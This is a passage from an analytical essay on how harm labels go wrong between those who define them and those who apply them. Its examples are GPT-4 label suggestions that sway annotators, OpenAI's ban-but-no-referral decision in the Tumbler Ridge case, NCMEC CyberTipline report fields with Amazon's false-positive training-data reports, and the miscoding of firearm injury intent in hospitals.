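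The annotators' labels moved towards GPT-4's reading. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked, but the experiment had no correct answers apart from the annotators' own to check this against. On a platform whose reviewers share the builders' definition but sometimes miss things, such a shift could be an improvement.

On the invented platform, showing reviewers the classifier's label would hide the mismatch. Its reviewers also start at 40 percent, because they count 200 of the builders' 500 threats as threats. If the label moved them as far as it moved the majorities in the experiment, they would confirm more than 400. Kappa between builders and reviewers would rise from 0.38 to about 0.8, although neither group had changed its definition. A manager would see near agreement, players would lose posts that reviewers had thought harmless, and the builders might later train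 the classifier on decisions its own labels had influenced. To measure the gap, the platform would need labels from reviewers who had not seen the classifier's.

Where the reviewers' definition of a threat is broader, a displayed "not a threat" label could lead them to clear a veiled warning they would otherwise have removed. The overlap figures cannot show how strong that effect is, because they count only the labels GPT-4 proposed, not those it left out.

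These figures may also not apply well to professional reviewers. The participants were crowdworkers who labelled about 20 excerpts with an unfamiliar list of themes, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist the suggestions more. A moderator who has applied the same guideline for a year probably has firmer views. But many moderators have only seconds for each item and may lose pay for disagreeing with a quality check, and both pressures favour accepting the label on the screen. An experiment on crowdworkers cannot show which influence is stronger.

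### Labels with a penalty attached

Suppose the invented platform suspends anyone whose message a reviewer confirms as a threat. The player's joke counts as a threat under the builders' definition, so a reviewer who applies that label suspends the player for teasing a friend. A reviewer who accepts the definition but objects to the penalty can prevent it only by recording "not a threat".

The penalty can therefore change how often reviewers use the label. If the platform replaced the suspension with a mild warning, some reviewers would probably start confirming jokes as threats, and the number of recorded threats would rise without any change in what players wrote or how anyone defined a threat. The experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues on judging rule violations is consistent with this.

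Reviewers with a broader definition would suspend people whom the rule's authors never meant to punish. If a user reported the message about the son's school, these reviewers would confirm it as a threat and suspend the sender. That may well be the right outcome, but the sender could cite the builders' definition on appeal, and a second reviewer who followed that definition would have to lift the suspension.

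Splitting the decision in two, as in the arrangement TSPA describes, avoids some of this. OpenAI's reviewers faced a two-part decision like this in the company's best-known referral case.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Canadian police say an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then shot five students and a teacher at a school. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account of hers in June 2025 without telling the police.

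O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled a user's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to law enforcement. The company banned the account for breaking the policy but did not refer it because, from what it could see at the time, it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

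According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. A spokeswoman said a referral would have required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI added that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

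OpenAI has described the flag's category only broadly. In a statement quoted in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, it said it tries to detect misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". Michigan Public (2026) reported that a lawsuit filed for an injured 12-year-old gives a more specific category, "gun violence activity and planning". If the complaint is right, the classifier's label already included planning, and the reviewers then had to decide whether the planning was credible and imminent.

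People also dispute who made the decision. Thirty further complaints, described by Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, allege that the investigations team recommended a referral and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs took part in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no role.

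OpenAI has since loosened its standard. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months before her letter. Under the new criteria, a user may pose an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under these criteria. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the authorities.

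The banned user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name. O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the automated systems flag possible violence.

### Different thresholds or different meanings

The automated system flagged the account for violence, and the company banned the user after finding that the account had broken its rules. Nothing either side has said suggests that builders and reviewers disagreed about whether the conversations belonged in that category.

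The simplest explanation, which fits OpenAI's version well, is that banning and referral had different thresholds and the account met only the lower one. "Lower" is slightly misleading, because a ban depends on what someone has done with ChatGPT, while a referral depends on what that person may do to somebody else. Being more certain that the account broke the rules would therefore not have helped the reviewers decide whether to call the police. Someone who poses no danger could write a graphic story about a massacre that plainly breaks the rules, while someone dangerous could calmly ask when a particular school opens.

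Separate thresholds explain how OpenAI could ban the user without referring her, but not why its staff disagreed. In the Wall Street Journal's account, some employees saw "potential real-world violence", which is weaker than an imminent risk. They may have accepted that the case fell short of the standard but thought the standard too strict. Or they may have understood "imminent" more broadly than the leaders did. In that case, reviewers and their managers would have differed over the definition of a term in the referral rule, which had no connection to how the builders had defined the flag.

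The lawsuits describe something closer to a contested judgement. One alleges that the employees found "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", according to IBTimes UK, and the later complaints use the phrase "credible threat". Both phrases nearly match the company's own standard, though they may be the lawyers' wording rather than the employees'. If the employees did use them in 2025, then either they and the leaders applied the same words to the same conversations and reached opposite conclusions, or the leaders overruled them for other reasons, as the complaints allege and OpenAI denies.

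O'Leary's letter for OpenAI refers to credible and imminent *planning*, while the company's spokeswoman referred to a credible and imminent *risk*. These could mean different things, since someone can pose a risk without writing down a plan. A reviewer looking for planning would search the conversation for a target, a weapon and a date, while one assessing risk might give more weight to several days of violent scenarios. The later change to the criteria suggests that a lack of details such as a target, weapon or date had counted against a referral, although OpenAI has not said so directly.

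That change is also the best evidence that the standard mattered. The conversations are the same as they were in 2025, so if OpenAI would now refer the account, it has changed either its rule or how it interprets the rule. However, the company made that statement two weeks after the shooting, when it could hardly have said otherwise. A looser rule will also send police to more people who were venting or writing fiction, which OpenAI had given as a reason for caution.

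The Canadian government seems to want an even broader standard. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said that Canadians expect AI companies to escalate credible warning signs of potential violence, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). His wording does not require the violence to be imminent. The police can also use information that a company's reviewers lack. Local officers had visited the suspect's home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it, the Wall Street Journal reported. A referral could have let the police consider the conversations together with that history, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack.

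The best-supported part of the explanation is that banning and referral had different standards. A mismatch over "imminent" or "planning" is plausible but unproven. To go further, an investigator would need the conversations, the criteria in force in June 2025 and anything the reviewers wrote at the time. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. In October 2026 the company asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

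## What happened to labels in US child abuse reporting

OpenAI could choose whether to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, but US law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline once they know it is on their services. They do not have to search for it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit funded mostly by government, runs the CyberTipline and passes the reports on to the police.

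### From platform to detective

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC works out where the reported user probably is and sends the report to the police there, most often outside the United States. Domestic reports go to federal agencies or to one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children. A task force may investigate a report, hand it to local police or close it.

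NCMEC and the platforms therefore share the builders' work. NCMEC designs the form and its labels, while each platform finds the material and decides which boxes to tick. The detectives are the frontline reviewers.

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, is based on a three-day visit to NCMEC's headquarters and interviews with 66 people about this chain, including 15 current and former platform employees, eight NCMEC staff and eight people who had worked in US law enforcement. The researchers found that two reports can look nearly identical to a detective even though one would lead to a child in danger and the other to nothing. About a quarter of the people they approached agreed to talk, and the platforms that took part are probably among the more conscientious, so the study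 is better evidence of how labels go wrong than of how often they do.

NCMEC adds its own label, either "referral" or "informational". A referral contains enough for the police to act on, usually user details, the image and a possible location. "Informational" covers both reports that contain too little to act on and reports of a viral image that companies have already reported many times. US police generally take "informational" to mean that they can ignore the report. Police forces also disagree about which reports should get that label. NCMEC told Grossman and colleagues that it had held a workshop to find out what the task forces agreed on, and had mainly learned how much they differed.

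### What the boxes do

A platform can tick several boxes for each file it reports. The table combines definitions of the boxes from ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)*, the manual for an open-source reporting tool, with explanations of how the boxes are used from Grossman and colleagues and NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

| Box | Meaning of a tick | Effect of a tick | If the box is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
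| Potential Meme | Someone seems to have shared the file without malice, for example as a joke | NCMEC marks the report informational | A detective has to process the report |
| Viral | The file is spreading rapidly between users | NCMEC can mark the report informational | A graphic image may look like an urgent new case |
| File Viewed by Company | Platform staff viewed the entire file | NCMEC and police can usually open it without a warrant | NCMEC will not open it for US police, who may need a warrant |
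| Generative AI | The platform believes that AI generated the file | Police can take this into account when setting priorities | NCMEC staff have to recognise AI-made files themselves |

The "Potential Meme" box records a judgement about motive. Sharing abuse material is a crime whatever the motive, so a platform must still report a meme that meets the legal definition. By ticking the box, the platform can add that the police probably have more urgent cases. Some platforms use it carefully and others never do. A platform can also miss a known meme, because a slight edit may change the image's hash, a short code that software uses to recognise copies.

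Whether someone can tell that an image is "viral" depends on how much of the internet they can see. NCMEC applies the label across platforms, but a small company that has seen an image once can't know that thousands of people are sharing it elsewhere. Most people who share viral images do so out of outrage. Without the label, detectives may take a sudden rise in reports of a very graphic image as a sign of something new.

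Both labels affect a large share of the work. NCMEC once received a million reports in a day because of a single meme, and has since let platforms bundle reports of the same viral material. Coffren (2025), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee for NCMEC, said that reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, and that they would have fallen by 7 million without bundling. Bundling therefore accounts for roughly 8.7 million of the drop, or almost a quarter of the 2023 total.

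### A meme with two labels

One platform classified a meme as child sexual abuse material, but NCMEC did not. Grossman and colleagues report that NCMEC told the platform it disagreed, and that the platform replied that it considered the meme abuse material and would keep reporting it. At least one police officer who knew the image agreed with NCMEC. The platform did not consistently tick the "Potential Meme" box, so detectives kept receiving large numbers of these reports.

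This was a definitional mismatch in the strict sense, since both organisations had looked at the same image and neither had made a mistake. The law covers the "lascivious exhibition" of a child's genitals, among other things. US courts decide what is lascivious by weighing factors such as the focus of the image, its setting and whether its maker meant to arouse the viewer. An employee of one platform, speaking of such disputes in general, said that different juries might decide differently and that nobody will assure a company that a file is legal or that the company has done what it needs to do.

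*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes an imagined but typical detective who spends 15 minutes closing three reports of a familiar meme and whose office gets hundreds of these reports a year. An officer told the researchers that closing a meme report takes several minutes because many task forces require detectives to fill in a number of fields. At five minutes each, 300 reports would take 25 hours. A report takes far longer if the detective first has to get a warrant to find out that the file is the meme.

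The two organisations could have avoided this without agreeing on the law. The platform could have kept calling the image illegal while ticking "Potential Meme" every time, and NCMEC would have marked the reports informational. The form already separated legality from urgency, but the platform did not reliably indicate urgency.

### Meta's reports in court

Grossman and colleagues did not name the platforms. In February 2026, Fallon McNulty, who heads the CyberTipline, made similar complaints about Meta to the jury in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company, filed in December 2023. According to *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026), McNulty had written to Meta in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with law enforcement. She testified that Meta repeatedly reported viral images and memes, and that problems with tagging them had gone on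 for years. She said about two-thirds of the task forces declined to accept Meta's tips at the time because of their quality.

McNulty also said that some reports about hacked accounts were linked only to the original owners, which led investigators to dead ends. The form had no label for hacked accounts. An officer in the Stanford study described guessing from a list of password changes that somebody had hacked an account, but having to investigate its owner anyway. He would have felt able to set such cases aside if the platform had written that it suspected hacking. Some platform employees refused to write down such hunches because a wrong one might come up in court and damage the prosecution. Grossman and colleagues recommended adding a separate marker for accounts that were probably hacked.

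In their opening arguments, Meta's lawyers stressed the company's relationship with NCMEC, which Meta has long supported with money as well as reports. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress in 2024 that the company finds and reports more of this content than anyone else in the industry. He was right about volume, since Facebook and Instagram filed about 29 million of the 36 million reports in 2023. But McNulty's complaint was about what the reports contained, and at that volume even a small share of untagged memes creates a lot of work for the police.

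Under cross-examination, McNulty agreed that the law lets a company choose what to include in a report, and said that NCMEC had seen improvement over the previous two years or so. The two-thirds figure comes only from her testimony, though as head of the tipline she was well placed to know.

### Who has viewed the file

The "File Viewed by Company" box exists because of the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. If a private company has already opened a file, police may generally repeat that search without a warrant, but they need one to go beyond it. In 2016 a federal appeals court held in *Ackerman* that NCMEC counts as part of the government or as its agent. NCMEC then stopped opening files for US cases unless the platform had viewed them or they were publicly available.

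The form's full wording asks whether the company viewed the "entire contents" of the file, and Grossman and colleagues found platforms answering different questions:

- At one platform, moderators stop a video as soon as they see abuse, partly for their own wellbeing. They have seen enough to be certain but have not seen the whole file, so the platform leaves the box empty and explains in a text field.
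- Some platforms tick it when nobody has opened this file but its hash matches one that an employee checked earlier, perhaps years ago.
- Others have people review files but have never built the step that ticks the box.

The second practice matters most in court. In *Wilson* (2021), an appeals court held that police need a warrant to open a file even if it matches one that was previously viewed, while two other appeals courts have allowed police to rely on such matches. A detective who opens a file without a warrant because the box is ticked could have the evidence excluded. Some federal investigators get a warrant even when the box is ticked, so a platform that fills it in correctly may not save them time.

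In 2023 NCMEC sent the task forces 591,917 actionable reports with at least one file. In 40 percent of them, the platform had not marked any file as viewed or publicly available. Some of those platforms had probably viewed the files. Others had good reasons not to, since each viewing can harm the moderator and some companies regard it as a further harm to the child.

### One box for everything to do with AI

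NCMEC has offered the "Generative AI" box since October 2023. According to the form's technical documentation, the box marks a file with content "believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence". Companies soon used it more broadly than that. Riana Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote the Stanford study, interviewed NCMEC again in February 2025 for a report on AI-generated abuse material. According to her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC knew by then that companies ticked the box for different reasons. A tick could mean that a user had generated an image, asked for one in words, or uploaded a known image along with a prompt. It could also mean that the company had found old photographs in data for training a model.

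In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them and OpenAI, in second place, 75,000. The headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. The next day the Times added in a correction, which Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes, that the figure also included attempts to create such material, but this was still wrong about most of the reports.

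A couple of months later, NCMEC wrote of an "alarming increase" without giving a breakdown. The press release for a Senate bill cited the newspaper article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. The bill was meant to keep abuse material out of AI models, but its sponsors had overlooked that most of the reports concerned this problem.

Bloomberg reported the explanation at the end of January 2026, in an investigation that The Star also published as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Before training its models, Amazon had been checking data collected from outside sources against a database of known abuse images, then removing and reporting the matches. It said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78 percent of the 485,000 reports therefore did not involve AI-generated images.

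Pfefferkorn at first concluded that all 380,000 were known images of real victims, which was also mistaken. Amazon had told Bloomberg that its scanning produced a high percentage of false positives. In an April 2026 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) put its reports from training data at 1,098,047 for all of 2025. Its staff had since reviewed them, confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and found the other 1,093,671 (99.60 percent) to be false positives. Amazon retracted those false reports.

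### The label, the threshold and the missing detail

The ambiguous box explains why the public misunderstood the reports, but not why nearly all of them were false or why the police could do nothing with them.

Pfefferkorn holds NCMEC responsible for the ambiguous box, because NCMEC controls the form and had known about the problem for at least a year. She wants options that state what part AI played in each report. NCMEC told her it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to allow "more granular and clearer reporting", and added that even the best form depends on what companies choose to enter. That is true, but Amazon could have ticked "found in training data" as easily as "Generative AI" if the form had offered it. Amazon had created a separate reporting account, Amazon AI Services, for material it found in data for AI projects, so NCMEC could tell where the reports came from,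 although outsiders who saw only the total could not.

The false positives came from the matching. An exact hash recognises only identical files, so companies often use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when somebody resizes or compresses a picture. Software then reports a match if

d(h₁, h₂) ≤ t,

where h₁ and h₂ are the two hashes, d is the distance between them and t is the greatest distance that counts as a match. A larger t catches more altered copies and more unrelated pictures. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately chosen an over-inclusive threshold to avoid missing anything.

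Amazon also says that it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged fewer than one item in 1,800. Real abuse material was so rare in the data that even this low error rate produced about 250 false matches for every true one, a precision of 0.4 percent. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the problem only that January and was very frustrated. Pfefferkorn agreed that Amazon should not knowingly flood NCMEC with such reports.

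NCMEC could not have discovered the false matches itself. By its account, the reports included neither the file nor its hash and gave almost no information about where Amazon had found the material. McNulty told Bloomberg that nothing could be done with the reports and that her team had been "really clear" with Amazon about this. Amazon answered that, because of how it obtained the data, it did not have the information needed for an actionable report. But by April it had given NCMEC web addresses, where available, for the confirmed material, so at least some of the missing information was recoverable. NCMEC could use the addresses to ask websites to take the images down.

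Fixing any one of these faults would have left the problems the others caused. If the report form had included a box for training data, newspapers would probably not have written about a flood of AI-made images, but NCMEC would still have received a million false reports. A stricter threshold would have cut the reports to a few thousand, too few to distort the statistics, but nobody could have traced them. If the reports had included web addresses but the threshold had stayed the same, somebody would have had to check about 250 pictures for each real one.

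### What the AI figures count now

NCMEC has since sorted its AI-related reports for 2025, about 1.5 million in total, into its own categories. Every figure except Amazon's is a rounded minimum.

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| AI involved in some way, but unclear how | 133,000 |
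| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chats | 3,000 |

Most of the reports that readers of the July headline would have imagined are in the row with 7,000. Elsewhere NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports of people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. That figure is the sum of three rows, and four-fifths of it comes from users who submitted a file without a text prompt, so it depends on counting those cases as attempts. The 133,000 unclear reports show that the box was ambiguous well beyond Amazon's reports.

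NCMEC's staff have identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025, so AI-made abuse material is not rare. Companies marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated. (That count must leave out most of Amazon's reports, presumably because they came without files.) Even if all of those marks were right, the companies found only about 7 percent as many as NCMEC's staff did. Companies thus failed to label most of the files that AI had made, and they also applied the AI label to many things it had not made.

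More careful figures have begun to circulate. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* cited a count by the child safety institute Childlight that is close to NCMEC's total excluding Amazon's reports. The article warned that a count of reports is not a count of victims or images, and that many reports do not establish what AI did.

### Why so little feedback reaches the platforms

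A platform that reports too much loses very little. When Grossman and colleagues did their interviews, a platform that failed to report abuse material risked a fine of $300,000, as well as public outrage. Considering only its own interests, it should report a file whenever

pL > c,

where p is the probability that a court would call the file illegal, L is the loss from having kept quiet, and c is the cost of filing a report. If an automated report costs a dollar and the loss is only the fine, a chance of one in 300,000 is enough. The real calculation is less extreme, because the duty begins only when a platform knows of an apparent violation. But the detective's time does not appear in it at all. An employee of a platform that had recently started reporting told the researchers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think," and then asked them whether that was right.

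NCMEC is reluctant to answer such questions in writing. If the government directs a company's search, the company becomes a government agent, and a court may throw out what it found. Since *Ackerman*, guidance from NCMEC might count as direction from the government. NCMEC told Grossman and colleagues that defence lawyers would use written guidance on the form to argue that it was advising companies what to report. It instead explains the form to new platforms on a call, and a platform often loses that knowledge when the employee who took the call leaves. NCMEC would rather leave written advice to the Tech Coalition, an industry group whose cheapest membership costs $10,000 a year.

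An NCMEC staff member thought it was not hard to work out which fields matter. A former platform employee disagreed, citing the time zone, which many platforms leave out even though police need it to interpret the time of an incident.

Detectives can record the outcome of a case in a structured form, which lets platforms see general statistics, but few find the time. Some officers believe that platforms already know what the police want and choose not to provide it. One small platform that checked every report by hand had never heard back about any of them. Another asked NCMEC three times how to improve and got no reply. A third had been automatically sending in files that its AI tool had wrongly flagged. NCMEC wrote to it about this so kindly that the platform did not realize how serious the problem was until it learned that NCMEC would name it publicly.

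The law allows some written advice. After the REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to cover child sex trafficking and online enticement, NCMEC published guidance for companies on the new categories, the *REPORT Act Guidelines*, which state that they create no obligation beyond the law. NCMEC also conceded to the Stanford researchers that it could say more openly which fields matter most and let companies decide whether to follow the advice. Its caution is therefore partly a choice, though an understandable one when a mistake could free an offender. In its policy summary *Briefly*, NCMEC asks for legislation that would encourage companies to include more information about users and victims in their reports.

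Companies can also approach NCMEC themselves, as Snap did in 2024 to recalibrate its reports, partly because police had commented on how usable they were. McNulty says her team had told Amazon plainly that its reports were useless, so legal caution does not explain that case. Amazon also helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. Pfefferkorn asks why, despite these ties, it took journalists to establish what the reports meant.

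Amazon has since added filters that it says greatly reduce false matches, and it has promised more detail where available. NCMEC confirms that reports from Amazon AI Services improved significantly in early 2026, as did those from Grindr and xAI. The form seems to have changed less. ROOST lists only one AI label, for files the platform believes are AI-generated, and no label for abuse material found in training data.

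## What clinical coding shows

Amazon discovered that nearly all of its reports were false when its staff rechecked the material. That kind of check is fairly easy in hospitals, because they keep patients' records long after the records have been labelled. Clinical coders translate these records into standard codes for billing, statistics and research, and some of the codes are harm labels. A hospital that treats a gunshot wound, for example, records whether the shooting was an assault, an accident or self-harm. Researchers can reread the record years later and see whether the label fits.

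### From notes to codes

Doctors write notes to help other staff treat the patient, and coders then turn those notes into data. *Barriers to data quality resulting from the process of coding health information* (Lucyk, Tang and Quan, 2017) reports interviews with 28 coders in Alberta, Canada, about how they do this. After a patient leaves, the chart goes to a records department. A coder reads the discharge summary, progress notes, test results and other documents, decides which diagnoses and procedures to record, and finds a code for each in the classification.

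Clinical coders are not allowed to diagnose patients. A doctor might note a patient's glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys work, without naming the stage of kidney disease. The coder must then enter "chronic kidney disease, unspecified", even if they can work out the stage from the rate.

Clinical coders' working conditions partly resemble moderators'. The Alberta coders had an average quota of about 25 charts a day, and one said that managers often called in people who missed it. Charts frequently arrived without the discharge summary, where the doctor gives the final diagnosis, and one coder put the share as high as 80 percent. Coders were supposed to go back to the chart once the summary came, but the quota left no time for that. National standards suggest returning unclear charts to the doctor, but urban hospitals strongly discouraged this.

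Canadian coders must pass a national examination, and their work is fairly accurate despite these pressures. When the country's health data institute recoded records from 2009–2010, it found 84.4 percent of the significant diagnoses in the charts. Training varies a good deal elsewhere. In England, according to Lucyk and colleagues, non-clinical office staff do the coding.

American hospitals employ medical records coders mainly for billing. They use ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Federal law requires them to follow guidelines published by the National Center for Health Statistics and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the big public insurance programmes. The American Hospital Association and the American Health Information Management Association, a professional body for health records staff, must also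 approve the guidelines. The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026) say that coders should review the entire record, and should follow the classification's own instructions where these differ from the guidelines.

### Assaults recorded as accidents

For an injury, the coder adds a code that combines the cause, such as a handgun, with the intent behind it. *Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding* (Miller, Azrael and colleagues, 2022) checked these codes for 1,227 gunshot patients treated at two hospitals in Boston and one in Seattle between October 2015 and December 2019. The researchers read each patient's record and decided the intent using a detailed manual. At least two of them read the records of 111 patients, and they disagreed about the intent in six.

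| Researchers' reading | Coders: accident | Coders: assault | Coders: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 148 | 8 | 12 | 168 |
| Assault | 234 | 555 | 48 | 837 |
| Self-harm | 9 | 0 | 115 | 124 |
| Police action | 9 | 2 | 32 | 43 |
| Undetermined | 32 | 16 | 7 | 55 |
| Total | 432 | 581 | 214 | 1,227 |

The coders recorded 234 of the 837 assaults (28 percent) as accidents, but only eight accidents as assaults. If they had mistaken accidents for assaults at the same rate, they would have done so about 47 times. Of the 432 shootings they recorded as accidents, the researchers considered only 148 (34.3 percent) accidental.

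The same hospitals also employ trauma registrars, who keep a separate register of serious injuries and whose job includes recording how each one happened. The registrars identified 96 percent of the assaults, and 93 percent of the shootings they recorded as accidents were accidents. This comparison covers 1,115 patients, because the registers covered slightly different years and one hospital's register excluded patients who were treated and sent home. Calculated from the published counts, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) is about 0.85 between the registrars and the researchers, and about 0.50 between the coders and the researchers.

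The researchers' answers are only one reading of the record, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they and the registrars could share a bias. But they cite an earlier study that used arrests rather than anyone's reading of the record. Patients with an "accident" code were nearly as likely as those with an "assault" code to be arrested for a violent crime after leaving hospital, which suggests that the codes don't separate two different groups of people.

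### Why the coders chose "accident"

One explanation is the official rule for missing information. A coder who cannot find the intent in the record has to enter "accident", and may enter "undetermined" only if the record states that the intent cannot be determined. Under the previous classification, ICD-9-CM, which American hospitals used through September 2015, coders entered "undetermined" whenever the intent was missing.

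The newer rule can make a correct decision look like a mistake. Suppose a man tells the doctor he was walking down the street, heard shots and realised he was wounded. Miller and colleagues' manual treats this as an assault, but a coder may see no stated intent and enter "accident", as the guidelines require. The researchers inferred 398 of the 837 assaults from circumstances like these, and coders recorded 35 percent of them as accidents. This part of the gap seems to come from different definitions, since each group was following its own written instructions.

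In the other 439 assaults, the record described violence explicitly, for instance by mentioning a robbery or a drive-by shooting, or by calling the shooter an "assailant". The rule for missing intent does not apply to these cases, yet coders recorded 22 percent of them as accidents, including 21 percent of the drive-by shootings.

Most of the problem was also there before the rule. Miller and colleagues examined records from the two Boston hospitals going back to 2008, when the default was still "undetermined". Coders identified 77.0 percent of assaults in that period, compared with 66.3 percent at all three hospitals later. Only 38.0 percent of the shootings they recorded as accidents had been accidents, compared with 34.3 percent later. The new default may have made coding less accurate, though adding the Seattle hospital could explain part of the change.

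Another rule may account for some of the 22 percent. Coders generally need the patient's own doctor, or another clinician responsible for the diagnosis, to document whatever they code. If only a nurse had written "drive-by shooting", a coder might have read the words but not been allowed to code from them. Miller and colleagues do not separate these cases from those in which the doctor described the assault.

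Coders may also have misunderstood the definition. The official scheme counts somebody hit by a stray bullet in a gunfight as an assault victim, but a coder could reasonably call the injury an accident because nobody aimed at that person. Miller and colleagues considered this possibility at the outset. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because coders made the same error in cases that involved a fight or a shooter whom the record called an assailant.

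The registrars' results suggest that the job itself affects how people code intent. Intent is central to a registrar's work, but for a billing coder it is an extra code that brings the hospital no money, so a coder with a pile of charts has little reason to search the notes for it. Miller and colleagues think that coders would do much better if supervisors audited these codes, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also could not tell which coder had handled which patient. A quarter of the coders may have nearly always entered "accident" for explicit assaults, or all of them may have done so about a quarter of the time. Miller and colleagues find the first more likely. If they are right, a hospital could fix much of the problem by talking to a few coders.

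### Two proposals for a new default

In March 2024 the ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee (2024), which hears proposals to change the American classification, considered two new defaults for firearm injuries. Deborah Azrael, a researcher on the hospital study, argued for "assault", and Tom Largo of Michigan's health department for "undetermined". The committee had discussed the subject at two meetings in 2023.

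Both proposals would change the classification's alphabetical index. A coder who looked up "gunshot wound" there found W34.00, the code for an accidental discharge. The revised index would lead instead to X95.9, an assault code, or to Y24.9, the code for undetermined intent. The committee's paper also included a planned exception that would let coders take the intent of a shooting from clinicians other than the patient's own doctor.

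AHIMA (2023), the coders' professional body, supported "assault" as the default code for gunshot wounds. It pointed out that the guidelines define a default code as the one for the condition people most commonly mean by a term. Most injuries are accidents, but most non-fatal gunshot wounds are assaults, so by that principle firearms need their own default. AHIMA did not expect the change alone to fix the errors, and it also asked for better training and published examples of how to code different kinds of shooting.

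The main objections come from a North Carolina study, *EMS injury cause codes more accurate than emergency department visit ICD-10-CM codes* (2024). Snyder, Ising and Waller read ambulance crews' accounts of 8,584 firearm cases from 2021 and 2022. They matched 3,401 of these to emergency department visits, where the codes identified just 18.2 percent of the assaults. They attribute the excess of cases coded as accidents to the official default, but the default cannot explain why a quarter of the visits had no firearm cause code.

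They nevertheless oppose making "assault" the default, because it would replace one kind of error with another. In their state, 51.3 percent of the cases were assaults, compared with 68.2 percent at Miller's three urban trauma centres. They argue that an inflated count could misdirect prevention money and further stigmatise racial and ethnic communities that already suffer most from gun violence. They are also wary of "undetermined", since health departments would find it harder to track shootings by intent.

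The two places differ less than their percentages suggest. The North Carolina figure includes people who died before reaching a hospital, and Snyder and colleagues left the intent undetermined in 19.7 percent of cases, compared with 4.5 percent in the hospital study. Among shootings with a known intent, assaults made up about 64 and 71 percent.

Miller and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of each proposal's effect at their hospitals. Coders recorded as accidents about 139 shootings that the researchers had inferred from the circumstances were assaults, and 32 whose intent the researchers could not determine. The estimate assumes that a new default would have changed only these cases.

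| | Current rule | Default "assault" | Default "undetermined" | Researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 581 | 752 | 581 | 837 |
| Accident | 432 | 261 | 261 | 168 |
| Undetermined | 55 | 55 | 226 | 55 |

With "assault" as the default, the hospitals would still have undercounted assaults. This estimate leaves out real accidents whose records did not mention intent, which the new default would have coded as assaults. The hospitals would have overcounted assaults only if there were more than 85 such cases. That seems unlikely, since the researchers found only 168 accidents in total at these hospitals, but a rural hospital that treats many hunting accidents could easily overcount. A default of "undetermined" would have reflected the missing information more accurately, but it would have left almost a fifth of patients without a known intent. Neither default would have corrected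 the cases coded as accidents whose records explicitly described an assault, so even in the improved counts only 57 percent of recorded accidents would have been real accidents.

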